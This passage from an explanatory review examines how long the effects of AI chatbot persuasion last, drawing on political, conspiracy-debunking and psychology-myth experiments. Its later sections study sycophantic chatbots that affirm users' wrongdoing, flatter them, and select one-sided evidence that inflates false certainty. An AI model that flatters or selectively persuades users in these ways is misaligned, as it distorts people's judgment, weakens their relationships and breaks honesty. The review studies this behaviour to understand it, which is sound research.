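| AI for Harris or Trump | about 1,900 | over 1 month | 2 to 3 pp | under 1 pp, not significant | 26% (groups) or 34% (slope) |
| Several AI models on British policies | 2,782 in all groups | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human persuaders on British policies | 2,782 in all groups | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp, not significant | 5% |

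### Does the fading slow down?

Suppose an effect fades at a constant rate, like a radioactive substance. If 40% is left after one month, then 40% of that is left after two months, which is 16%, and so on. After ten months almost nothing would remain:

$$0.4^{10}\approx 0.0001=0.01\%$$

At that rate, an immediate effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points. The shorter delay in their third study doesn't explain the difference, because decay at a constant rate would leave only 1% of the effect even after five months.

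So either the fading slows down, or the newer conversations faded more slowly from the start. A simple way to describe a slowdown is to split the effect into a part that lasts and a part that doesn't. If 15% of the effect is permanent and the other 85% halves every 17 days, retention after $t$ days is:

$$R(t)=0.15+0.85\times 2^{-t/17}$$

After 30 days, the fading part has shrunk from 85% to 25% of the initial effect, so 40% remains when the lasting 15% is included. After ten months, almost only the lasting 15% remains. The curve matches the one-month figure from the *Levers* experiment and is very close to the 14% in the later experiment.

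That is less impressive than it sounds. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the size of the lasting part and the speed of the fading, and it has to match two measurements. Many other curves can do the same. One of them is $(1+6.5m)^{-0.46}$, with $m$ for the number of months, which fades ever more slowly but has no permanent part at all. Here is what the three curves predict:

| Time since the conversation | Constant rate | Lasting part plus fading part | Ever slower, nothing permanent |
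|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 79% | 65% |
| 1 month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 months | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 years | practically 0% | 15% | 10% |

The last two columns match at one month and ten months because both curves were chosen to fit at those times. They differ in whether any of the change in opinion is permanent, and no experiment has followed people long enough to find out.

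A bigger problem is that the two measurements come from different experiments. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o across a wide range of issues. The later figure is mostly for newer models, on ten issues that champion debaters had picked as the ones they could argue best. Nobody surveyed those later participants after one month. If they had kept 82% of the effect in the first month, and 82% of the remainder each month after that, about 14% would be left after ten months. A constant rate of decay could therefore explain the later figure without any lasting effect. But keeping 82% after one month would be far above anything in the other political experiments, so it seems more likely that the decay slowed, though this hasn't been measured.

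The two-part curve also doesn't fit the tuition experiment well. It predicts that 35% of the initial change remains after five weeks, but the average answer had kept 57%, and even the low end of its range was 39%. Measured by the number of supporters, 37% to 45% of the change remained, which is closer to the prediction. A single curve is unlikely to fit every issue, so the 17-day half-life is best treated as an illustration.

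Surveying the same people after one month and again after three would make these possibilities much easier to tell apart. At three months, 6% of the opinion change would remain under constant decay from 40%, 17% under the two-part curve, 25% under the ever-slower curve, and 55% under constant decay from 82%.

### Human persuaders

So far, there is little evidence that opinions changed by a chatbot fade any differently from opinions changed by a person. The tuition experiment offers the cleanest comparison, because the chatbot and the teacher's video argued for the same policy and had nearly the same initial effect. After five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained. The video was also a demanding comparison, because Chen and colleagues chose it for having been unusually persuasive in earlier research.

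Deep canvassing, a form of human persuasion, has a reputation for lasting effects. A campaigner has a long conversation with a voter, listens without judging and swaps personal experiences instead of reciting arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested professional canvassers partly because field experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had found that conversations at voters' doors durably shifted political attitudes.

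The study's canvasser results don't settle whether people change opinions more lastingly than AI does. The canvassers came from a commercial fundraising firm and texted strangers, so the study didn't test speaking to people or meeting them at their doors. The follow-up result also pools the canvassers with debaters and members of the public, so the average could hide a lasting effect of the canvassers alone.

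Researchers have tested deep canvassing by chatbots. Chen and colleagues wrote their chatbot's instructions largely from the training materials of earlier canvassing experiments, and told it to listen, show compassion and make itself vulnerable. The chatbot was as persuasive as the video, and its effect lasted equally well. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. That comparison covers only the immediate effect. A gentler conversation could in principle change opinions less at first, yet a larger share of that change could last. Testing this would require following up each style separately.

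### Is 1.9 points a lot?

The effect had mostly gone. A person who rated a policy at 50 before the conversation and at 63 after it would be back at about 52 by the following year, a net change few people would notice in themselves. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee questioned whether the immediate effect in the Trump and Harris experiment, 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, would matter in a national election full of competing messages. That doubt, if it is reasonable, is stronger after two thirds of the effect has faded.

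The experiments may also overstate how much people are persuaded, since participants are paid to sit through the whole argument. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a persuasive video's effect would carry over to a real advertisement that viewers couldn't skip, one day after they saw it. The median guess was 14%. The effect probably doesn't shrink that much for people who open a chatbot because they want its opinion, but it does for a campaign that has to draw reluctant voters into a conversation.

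The other reading is that the effect lasted a long time given how little caused it. Participants had one short text chat on each issue with a stranger. A difference was still detectable after five to ten months of news, arguments with friends and other people's attempts to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a difference lasting for months is hard to explain by careless answers or by people telling researchers what they want to hear. A second referee of the Trump and Harris paper found even its partly durable effect especially noteworthy, because opinions about Trump are thought to be so hard to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same experiment, cites the third of the effect that remained as evidence against the suspicion that such shifts are volatile and don't matter.

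The second reading describes the data correctly, and the first is right about the size of the effect on any one person. Which matters more depends on when people act on the opinion. Chen and colleagues calculated that a campaign could pay people on Prolific to talk to its chatbot for about $2.39 each. With an effect of 5 points five weeks later, each additional supporter would cost about $48. If the effect instead shrank to 14% of its initial 15.5 points, as it might over ten months, each would cost about $110. A campaign would do much better to talk to people in the last month before a vote, which is also when a faulty chatbot would do the most political damage.

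These figures all come from people who stopped talking to the chatbot. Someone who asks the same chatbot about politics every week is influenced again long before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is not yet known whether repeated conversations keep the effect at its initial size, increase it, or stop working after the first few.

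## Why do some changes last while others fade?

In the political experiments, at least about half of a chatbot's effect had faded within five weeks. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, treated participants' average belief was the same after two months as right after the conversation. Psychologists had explanations for differences like this long before chatbots existed, and those explanations lead to different predictions. Experiments with AI can test only some of these predictions, because most don't follow up with participants after the conversation ends.

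### Thinking about the arguments

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message, for example by comparing them with what one already knows and looking for objections. People do this when an issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to judge it. Otherwise they rely on shortcuts, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Elaboration and shortcuts can change an opinion by the same amount at first. According to the model, the change should last longer in people who thought about the arguments, because they have connected the new opinion to other things they know.

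*Just the Facts* shows that arguments did most of the work in debunking conversations. In its first study, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4 in one of eight conditions:

| Condition | Average fall in belief (pp) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
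| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated the belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| Model told to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Without facts or reasoning, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. An earlier version of *Just the Facts* reported that this had no effect, but the current version reports that belief fell by 3.8 points. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since the first study had no untreated group and, in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who only chatted about an unrelated topic. The differences among the other seven conditions mean little, because the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points.

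These results fit the elaboration likelihood model but don't test its prediction about time. To test that prediction, the researchers would have to recontact the people who heard stories and appeals to empathy and see whether they returned to their theory sooner than those who heard facts.

The 2024 experiment might already contain a partial test of whether careful thought makes a change last. People who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed their minds more during the conversation, by 3.7 points per standard deviation of that trait. If careful thought does make a change last, they should also have kept a larger share of it two months later. The trait measure isn't ideal, since participants filled it in about 12 days after the conversation, and being persuaded may have made some of them feel more open-minded.

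Political persuasion by AI seems to leave less room for careful thought. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and found that an AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A conversation with AI contained about 37 checkable factual claims. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the immediate persuasive effect.

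Few people can examine 37 claims closely in 14 minutes. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. AI still kept 14% of its effect after five to ten months, compared with 5% for human persuaders, although Hackenburg and colleagues had thought these conditions might make AI's effects fade faster.

This is only weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model. The estimate of the humans' remaining effect was so uncertain that they could have kept a larger share of their initial effect than AI did. The researchers also didn't measure how carefully people thought. A better test would compare the slowed-down AI with the normal one at the follow-up. The slowed-down AI wrote shorter messages with fewer claims, and people had more time to think about each one. Its effect was smaller at first, but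 it should have shrunk less if careful thought makes a change last.

How long a change lasts also depends on why making more claims is more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't establish. A long list of claims might make a case look strong. That would be one of Petty and Cacioppo's shortcuts, so the effect should wear off quickly. A long list might instead make a person more likely to come across the one argument that convinces her, and the effect could then last as long as she remembers that argument.

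### Remembering arguments and producing them

If an opinion depends on arguments, it should weaken as people forget them. People forget a lot in the first days and less later, which resembles the slowing decay that the political results suggest. But people can forget an argument and keep the conclusion. Someone may stay convinced that the moon landing happened without remembering that a rod held the flag out. This is one reason people sometimes keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

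To test the role of memory, researchers would need to ask people at the follow-up what they remember and check whether those who remember more have kept more of the change. Hackenburg and colleagues asked only for people's opinions again and, in their fundraising study, for another donation.

A related idea is that people hold on better to reasons they come up with themselves. If so, the effects of conversations in which people do much of the reasoning should outlast those of messages they only read or watch. The tuition experiment provides some evidence against this, because the effect of a teacher's video lasted as well as the chatbot's, even though watching it required no reasoning out loud.

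The second study in *Just the Facts* replaced the debunking dialogue with a single AI message about the person's theory. The message had about 79% of the dialogue's immediate effect (interval 58% to 101%), so most of that effect doesn't require a dialogue. The study had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the dialogue's effect would have lasted longer than the message's.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, did follow people for two months. They adapted the conspiracy experiment to myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Each of 375 participants rated 16 myths and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. Some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which knew their reasons and argued against them. Others read a textbook-style passage correcting the same myth, and a control group chatted with the model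 about something neutral. These are the average ratings of people who answered every survey:

| | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking dialogue | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After adjusting for starting beliefs, the dialogue's effect compared with the neutral chat was 36.6 points immediately and 20.0 points at two months, so about 55% of it remained. The passage's effect fell from 26.8 to 11.9 points, so about 44% remained. The immediate figures include people who later dropped out. The dialogue's higher percentage would be expected if taking part in the argument helps a change last, but the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two percentages.

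In Corbett and Tangen's study, the dialogue's lead over the passage was 9.8 points right after, 12.2 at ten days and 8.1 at two months, which doesn't look much like the two converging. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and detected no change in that lead, although they couldn't rule out a change of more than 5 points. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the dialogue and the passage did converge, because the difference between them was no longer significant at two months. They suggest that the chat made the correction easy to follow, that people can mistake that ease for truth, and that this feeling wore off.

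### Two changes without visible decay

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, people did much more of the reasoning themselves. Half of the 400 participants had a structured conversation of about 12 minutes with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The other half had an unrelated chat of the same length. In the structured conversation, the model kept its replies short and ended each with a question. Participants explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations and then gave their own examples.

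The conversation raised humility by 0.187 points on a 7-point questionnaire scale compared with the control chat, and the effect was the same size two weeks later. Of the 400 participants, 346 completed all three surveys, with nearly equal numbers from the two groups.

Some of the effect could have faded even though the two estimates are the same. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so nearly half of the effect could have disappeared. Ruling out a loss of more than a tenth would require an interval about five times narrower, which would take about 24 times as many people, or roughly 9,600.

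The lasting effect fits the idea that people hold on to reasons they come up with themselves, but something else may have caused it, because the study had no group that only read about humility. The questionnaire also asks people whether they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." After spending 12 minutes learning that humility is good, people know which answer looks better, and they may still choose it for that reason two weeks later.

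*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that grew over time. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating without telling them, arguing for a lower rating if the first one was above 5 and a higher rating if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral.

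The researchers divided each change by the starting rating and counted movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. This index was 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. But the control index rose too, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. The published test result implies an interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.25 for the later gap, so the effect could have almost vanished or more than doubled over the two weeks.

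The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, except when someone had started at exactly 5. Regression to the mean also moves ratings towards the middle, and the control index doesn't correct for this because it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. The researchers scored a fall from 8 to 7 as +0.125 for an act the chatbot had argued about, but as −0.125 for a control act.

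A supplementary analysis makes the comparison fairer by limiting the control acts to those that people had initially rated above 5. Over the two weeks after the session, ratings of these acts fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two narrowed, so the effect was shrinking, although Teng and colleagues take these results as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

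A study of 47 people can show that a large effect is still present after two weeks, but it can't rule out that the effect has partly faded, and it provides little evidence about what happens after several months.

### Opposing messages, other beliefs and friends

Effects may also fade because people hear opposing messages after the chat. If so, they should fade fastest on topics that people constantly argue about. The political results loosely fit this prediction. A smaller share of the effect remained in the Trump and Harris experiment than in the one on tuition fees, a less prominent issue. But those experiments differed in many other ways, and neither randomly varied what people heard afterwards.

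For conspiracy theories, later messages may even help the change last. Someone who has begun to doubt that the moon landing was faked will find that most news reports and reference works agree with the chatbot, whereas someone persuaded to support a policy will keep hearing from its opponents.

A change may also last longer when a person's related beliefs change too, because they can support the new view. If a man stops believing one conspiracy theory but still thinks the government lies about everything, his general distrust may lead him back to it. In the 2024 experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories fell along with belief in the one under discussion. Corbett and Tangen found no such spread to other psychology myths, which seem to be fairly isolated mistakes. This difference could help explain why the conspiracy result looked more durable.

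*Just the Facts* found no clear sign that debunking worked less well when people said those close to them agreed with their theory, although friends and family who share the old belief should also pull people back to it. In the quarter of the sample who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

But this result is too uncertain to rule out a role for friends. The effect was an estimated 6.5 points smaller for people whose friends and family all agreed with them than for people with nobody on their side. The interval runs from 18.8 points smaller to 6.0 points larger, which is wide given that the average effect was about 13 points. Participants also gave their ratings before they could talk to anyone, so the ratings don't measure whether friends undo the change later.

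### Conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions

Changes in conspiracy beliefs seemed to last better than changes in policy opinions, and the length of follow-up can't explain the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 60% of the effect on policy opinions was gone after one month, while the conspiracy result covers two months.

A more promising but incomplete explanation is that conspiracy theories are about facts, while policies also involve values. Evidence can settle whether explosives brought down a building, but not how much a city should care about tenants compared with landlords. A person may therefore accept everything the chatbot said about rent control and still weigh it differently a month later. But being about facts is clearly not enough to protect a change from fading. The myth about using 10% of our brains is also a question of fact, and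 retention in the psychology experiment was about 55% at two months, close to the 57% for average opinions on tuition after five weeks.

Personal tailoring isn't enough to make a change last either. The chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories and psychology myths both had each person's own reasons for their belief, but the effect on psychology myths shrank. How often a topic comes up in daily life might matter more. Few people discuss the moon landing every week, whereas news about immigration or the cost of housing is hard to avoid. But psychology myths probably don't come up often either, so this wouldn't explain why that effect shrank.

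The gap between the debunking and neutral groups shrank mostly because belief fell in the neutral group. Average belief in the debunking group went from 91.2 to 52.3 and was back up to only 57.1 at two months, so 88% of the original drop remained. Meanwhile, the neutral group's average fell by 10 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that this fall accounts for about 62% of the narrowing, assuming people dropped out of the study at random.

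The headline result for conspiracy beliefs is based only on the treated group. If belief in that experiment's control group fell by 10 points, retention would be only 40%, about the same as for political opinions.

The real fall was probably smaller. Corbett and Tangen picked the highest of 16 ratings for each person, and the highest of many ratings is especially likely to be lower the next time. In the conspiracy experiment, people named a theory themselves. The effect on other conspiracy theories also seemed to last well, and that estimate does subtract the control group's change. The changes in conspiracy beliefs were probably more lasting than those in policy opinions, but the difference is likely to be smaller than it looks.

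To find out whether the difference is real, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss a conspiracy theory, a policy or something neutral with the same model. Everyone would rate both the theory and the policy, and again after one and three months. The survey could separate facts from values by asking whether rent control reduces building and whether the city should introduce it. If changes in factual beliefs last longer, people would keep more of their change on the first question than on the second. To test tailoring, researchers could have the model argue against the participant's own reasons in half of the conversations and against another believer's reasons in the rest. They could also send opposing messages to a random half of the participants over the following weeks.

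Testing whether false beliefs last as long as corrections would take a different experiment, in which a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. Both effects should last equally well if a change lasts simply because it concerns a fact, but the false belief should fade faster if a change lasts because the rest of the world keeps confirming it. This comparison matters most for a faulty chatbot, but it is also the hardest to run, because researchers would have to leave people misled until the follow-up.

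## Does validation by a sycophantic model last as long as persuasion?

Nobody knows how long the effect of validation by a sycophantic chatbot lasts. In most experiments so far, a chatbot moved people towards a view they didn't hold, whereas a sycophantic model mostly tells people they were already right. Researchers have measured the effect of sycophancy right after one conversation and during three weeks of regular use, but as of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have surveyed people again after the chatbot stopped flattering them.

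### Feeling in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, take the user's side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that all of these posters did, but the models affirmed their behaviour 51% of the time on average. Across these posts, general requests for advice and statements about harmful acts, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

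Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such replies do to users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones:

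| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, the live chat's effect would be about 17 points on feeling in the right and about 8 points on willingness to repair the relationship. The 17-point effect is close to the immediate effect in Study 1 of the 2024 conspiracy experiment. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

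Participants gave all these ratings right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The paper describes no follow-up, so its results show an immediate effect but not how long it lasts.

The study also has no neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so they compared a sycophantic model with a critical one. In the live chats, people's average rating of how much they felt in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic model and 4.2 with the critical one. Without any chat, they might have averaged anywhere from 4.2 to 5.2. If the critical model lowered its group's ratings, part of the 17-percentage-point gap is ordinary persuasion, and the gap would shrink over the following month as the effect of the criticism faded.

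The choice of conflicts also affects how much people's views change. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts partly so that people could still change their minds. People who made up their minds about a quarrel years ago would probably change their views less.

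A follow-up of the live chats would have been feasible. If 40% of the effect on participants' feeling that they were in the right had remained after a month, the remaining effect would have been 0.41 points. The 95% interval around the immediate effect was only about 0.23 points either way, so a study of that size would probably have detected the remaining effect even with a third of the participants missing.

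The harder problem is that researchers who mislead people owe them an explanation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same questions about rightness and repair, and afterwards the researchers told every participant that they had assigned the AI's flattering stance and that it was not an actual judgement. Surveying these participants a month later would measure the effect of validation followed by a correction, but many users of a faulty chatbot get only the validation.

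### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the longest experiment on validation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A second processing step removed any leftover praise from the neutral version's replies.

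Here are the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups, in standard deviations (*d*):

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between asking the chatbot and asking close people for advice | smaller, 0.19 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | lower, 0.20 | yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | no |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | no |
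| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | no |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | 0.11 | no |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. The average person in the higher-scoring group would score above about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral one.

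People in the sycophantic group were also no more certain of their views after each conversation than people in the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did.

That result does not fit well with the 17 pp in the live chats, although two researchers worked on both papers. The outcomes differ slightly, since blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. But the results most likely differ because of the comparison group. Flattery has a large effect compared with criticism and a much smaller one compared with a neutral conversation.

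The paper doesn't show whether any effects lasted after people stopped using the chatbot, because the last survey it describes came at the end of the three weeks. Its discussion says sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user", but the evidence covers only people who were still having four conversations a week. They are comparable to the households in Allcott and Rogers' energy experiments that kept receiving the programme.

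The weekly ratings hint at how long the effect lasts. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. Suppose each conversation adds the same amount to the shift and people keep 90% of the total until the next conversation. The shift would then roughly double between the end of the first week (four conversations) and the end of the third (twelve). If people kept only 20%, it would be level from the first week on.

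If the shift did stay about level, each conversation may have renewed an effect that was fading quickly. Or people may have formed a lasting opinion of the chatbot in the first few sessions, which later sessions didn't change. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to stop the conversations and ask people again later.

A follow-up that simply compares two groups would need roughly 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would be about 50% retention. This experiment had fewer people than that in all four groups together.

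Some of these effects may depend on the chatbot staying as it is. Participants answered the weekly question about the particular chatbot they were using, and those who preferred it tended to feel more understood by it, not more certain. Participants were less satisfied with other people where the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as other people did. This correlation doesn't prove the cause, but if the comparison made friends and family seem disappointing, a fix that makes the chatbot less flattering could remove the comparison and let satisfaction recover.

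Users might instead look for another chatbot that flatters them. In another experiment in the same paper, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### More extreme and more certain

Validation and persuasion are easiest to compare on political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. In the three-week experiment, by contrast, self-ratings against the average person didn't change detectably.

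In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. Some got a chatbot with no special instructions, some got one that affirmed their view, and others got one that questioned it. They rated their agreement and certainty before and after the conversation. Hedrih mentions no later survey. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

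The third experiment gives more evidence about what might last. It separated two things that a sycophantic chatbot usually does together, presenting facts that favour the user's side and praising the user. The one-sided facts accounted for people becoming more extreme and more certain, while the praise accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat.

When a chatbot gives a supporter of gun control ten more facts in favour of it, it is persuading her further in the direction she already leaned. The shift in her attitude should therefore fade at roughly the rate in the political experiments, perhaps somewhat more slowly because she keeps her original reasons. If the chatbot's praise makes people enjoy the conversation, they are more likely to come back and hear more one-sided facts, which would sustain the effect even if the effect of each conversation fades.

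### Five examples that prove nothing

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths) uses a mathematical model to show how someone could become more certain without being flattered or reasoning badly. In the model, the user doesn't know that the chatbot picks examples to suit her hypothesis, so she counts each one as independent evidence.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her manager wants her gone. She gives the chatbot six months of his emails and mentions her suspicion, and it picks out five curt ones. She reasons that a curt email is twice as likely from a manager who wants her gone as from one who is merely busy. Each email therefore doubles the odds:

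$$1\times 2\times 2\times 2\times 2\times 2=32$$

Odds of 32 to 1 are a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. But almost any manager sends five curt emails in six months. The chatbot was equally likely to find them whether she was right or wrong, so her estimate should still be 50%.

After the company fixes the chatbot, she is still at 97%, because she doesn't learn from the fix how the old model chose the emails. If she knew, she could discard them and return to 50% at once. Otherwise, she has no reason to revise her view until she sees new evidence. Five emails that point equally strongly the other way would take her back to 50%, and she would need another five to be 97% confident that he is merely busy. Without the faulty chatbot, she would have needed only the first five to be that confident.

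The model also shows why a survey could miss the harm. Imagine a colleague who is equally unsure but leans towards the idea that the manager is busy. The chatbot finds him five friendly emails, and he ends up 97% sure of that. Their average belief that the manager wants her gone is still 50%, even though both people have become much too certain. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when people choose their hypotheses in proportion to how likely the evidence makes them, the sycophant's examples do not change the group's average belief. An experiment that measured only that average would therefore find no effect.

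The ideal reasoner's confidence lasts because the model assumes she has perfect memory, so none of this is evidence about how quickly confidence fades in real people. A real person might forget the five emails within a week, but she could still be sure about her manager.

Batista and Griffiths tested part of the argument on 557 people with a number puzzle. Everyone saw 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and after each of the first two rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another example. These are four of the five groups:

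| Examples people received | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples chosen to contradict their guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples chosen to fit their guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 gave by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, which got enthusiastic praise but no particular kind of example, 11.8% found the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using one told to confirm their guesses. People who saw only fitting examples and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

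The median participant took 5.4 minutes, and the study took no later measurements. The confidence figures are also slightly uncertain because 16.1% of the random-number group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group with fitting examples. Those who left may have been the people who were stuck.

The fall of nearly 57 points is the most relevant result for durability, because confidence in a wrong guess collapsed after only two examples chosen without regard to that guess. This suggests a repaired chatbot could quickly undo false certainty if the user brings it the same question. But the people whose confidence fell had not been given sycophantic examples first. A closer test would give people fitting examples for three rounds, then switch to random ones without telling them and record how fast their confidence falls. Number puzzles are also unusually easy to correct. A single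 example such as 8-2-20 rules out a rule about going up by two, while no single email could rule out a mistaken belief in the case of the woman and her manager.

### Reasons to expect validation to outlast persuasion

Even if the extra certainty from validation fades, the belief still has the support it had before the chatbot affirmed it, including memories, habits and friends who agree. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot argued against beliefs that people already held, so its effect had to last despite this kind of support.

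People validated by a chatbot may also hear less opposition. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. After the sycophantic chat, people felt more strongly than after the neutral one that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26), and they expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). If this keeps them from talking to that person, they miss the most likely source of an objection. The experiment did not measure whether they went on to talk to anyone.

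People also tend not to notice the bias. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Some participants in the conflict experiments called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied whether the reply came from a human or an AI, people who saw the reply as more objective were also more affected by flattery. People are probably less likely to re-examine advice that seemed fair, even when they later read that the model had a fault.

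Noticing flattery may not be enough to prevent its influence either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that people who saw warnings about flattery viewed the chatbot differently, but the chatbot still influenced them.

A repaired model might have trouble changing users' minds because they like it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with an objective chatbot, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic ones. On five-point scales, they rated the objective chatbot about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one on respect and 0.5 points lower on trust. Someone used to the old model may think the new one disagrees with them because it is a worse product.

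### Reasons to expect it to fade

The argument that the effects of validation last depends on those effects being sizeable in the first place. With a neutral comparison, the three-week effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, and several other effects were indistinguishable from zero. *Tailored to you* (2026), a multi-session experiment on personalised chatbots, found no detectable effect on people's general confidence in their own abilities by the fifth session. This evidence is only indirect, because personalisation isn't the same as flattery.

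*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that validation does not always do immediate harm. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

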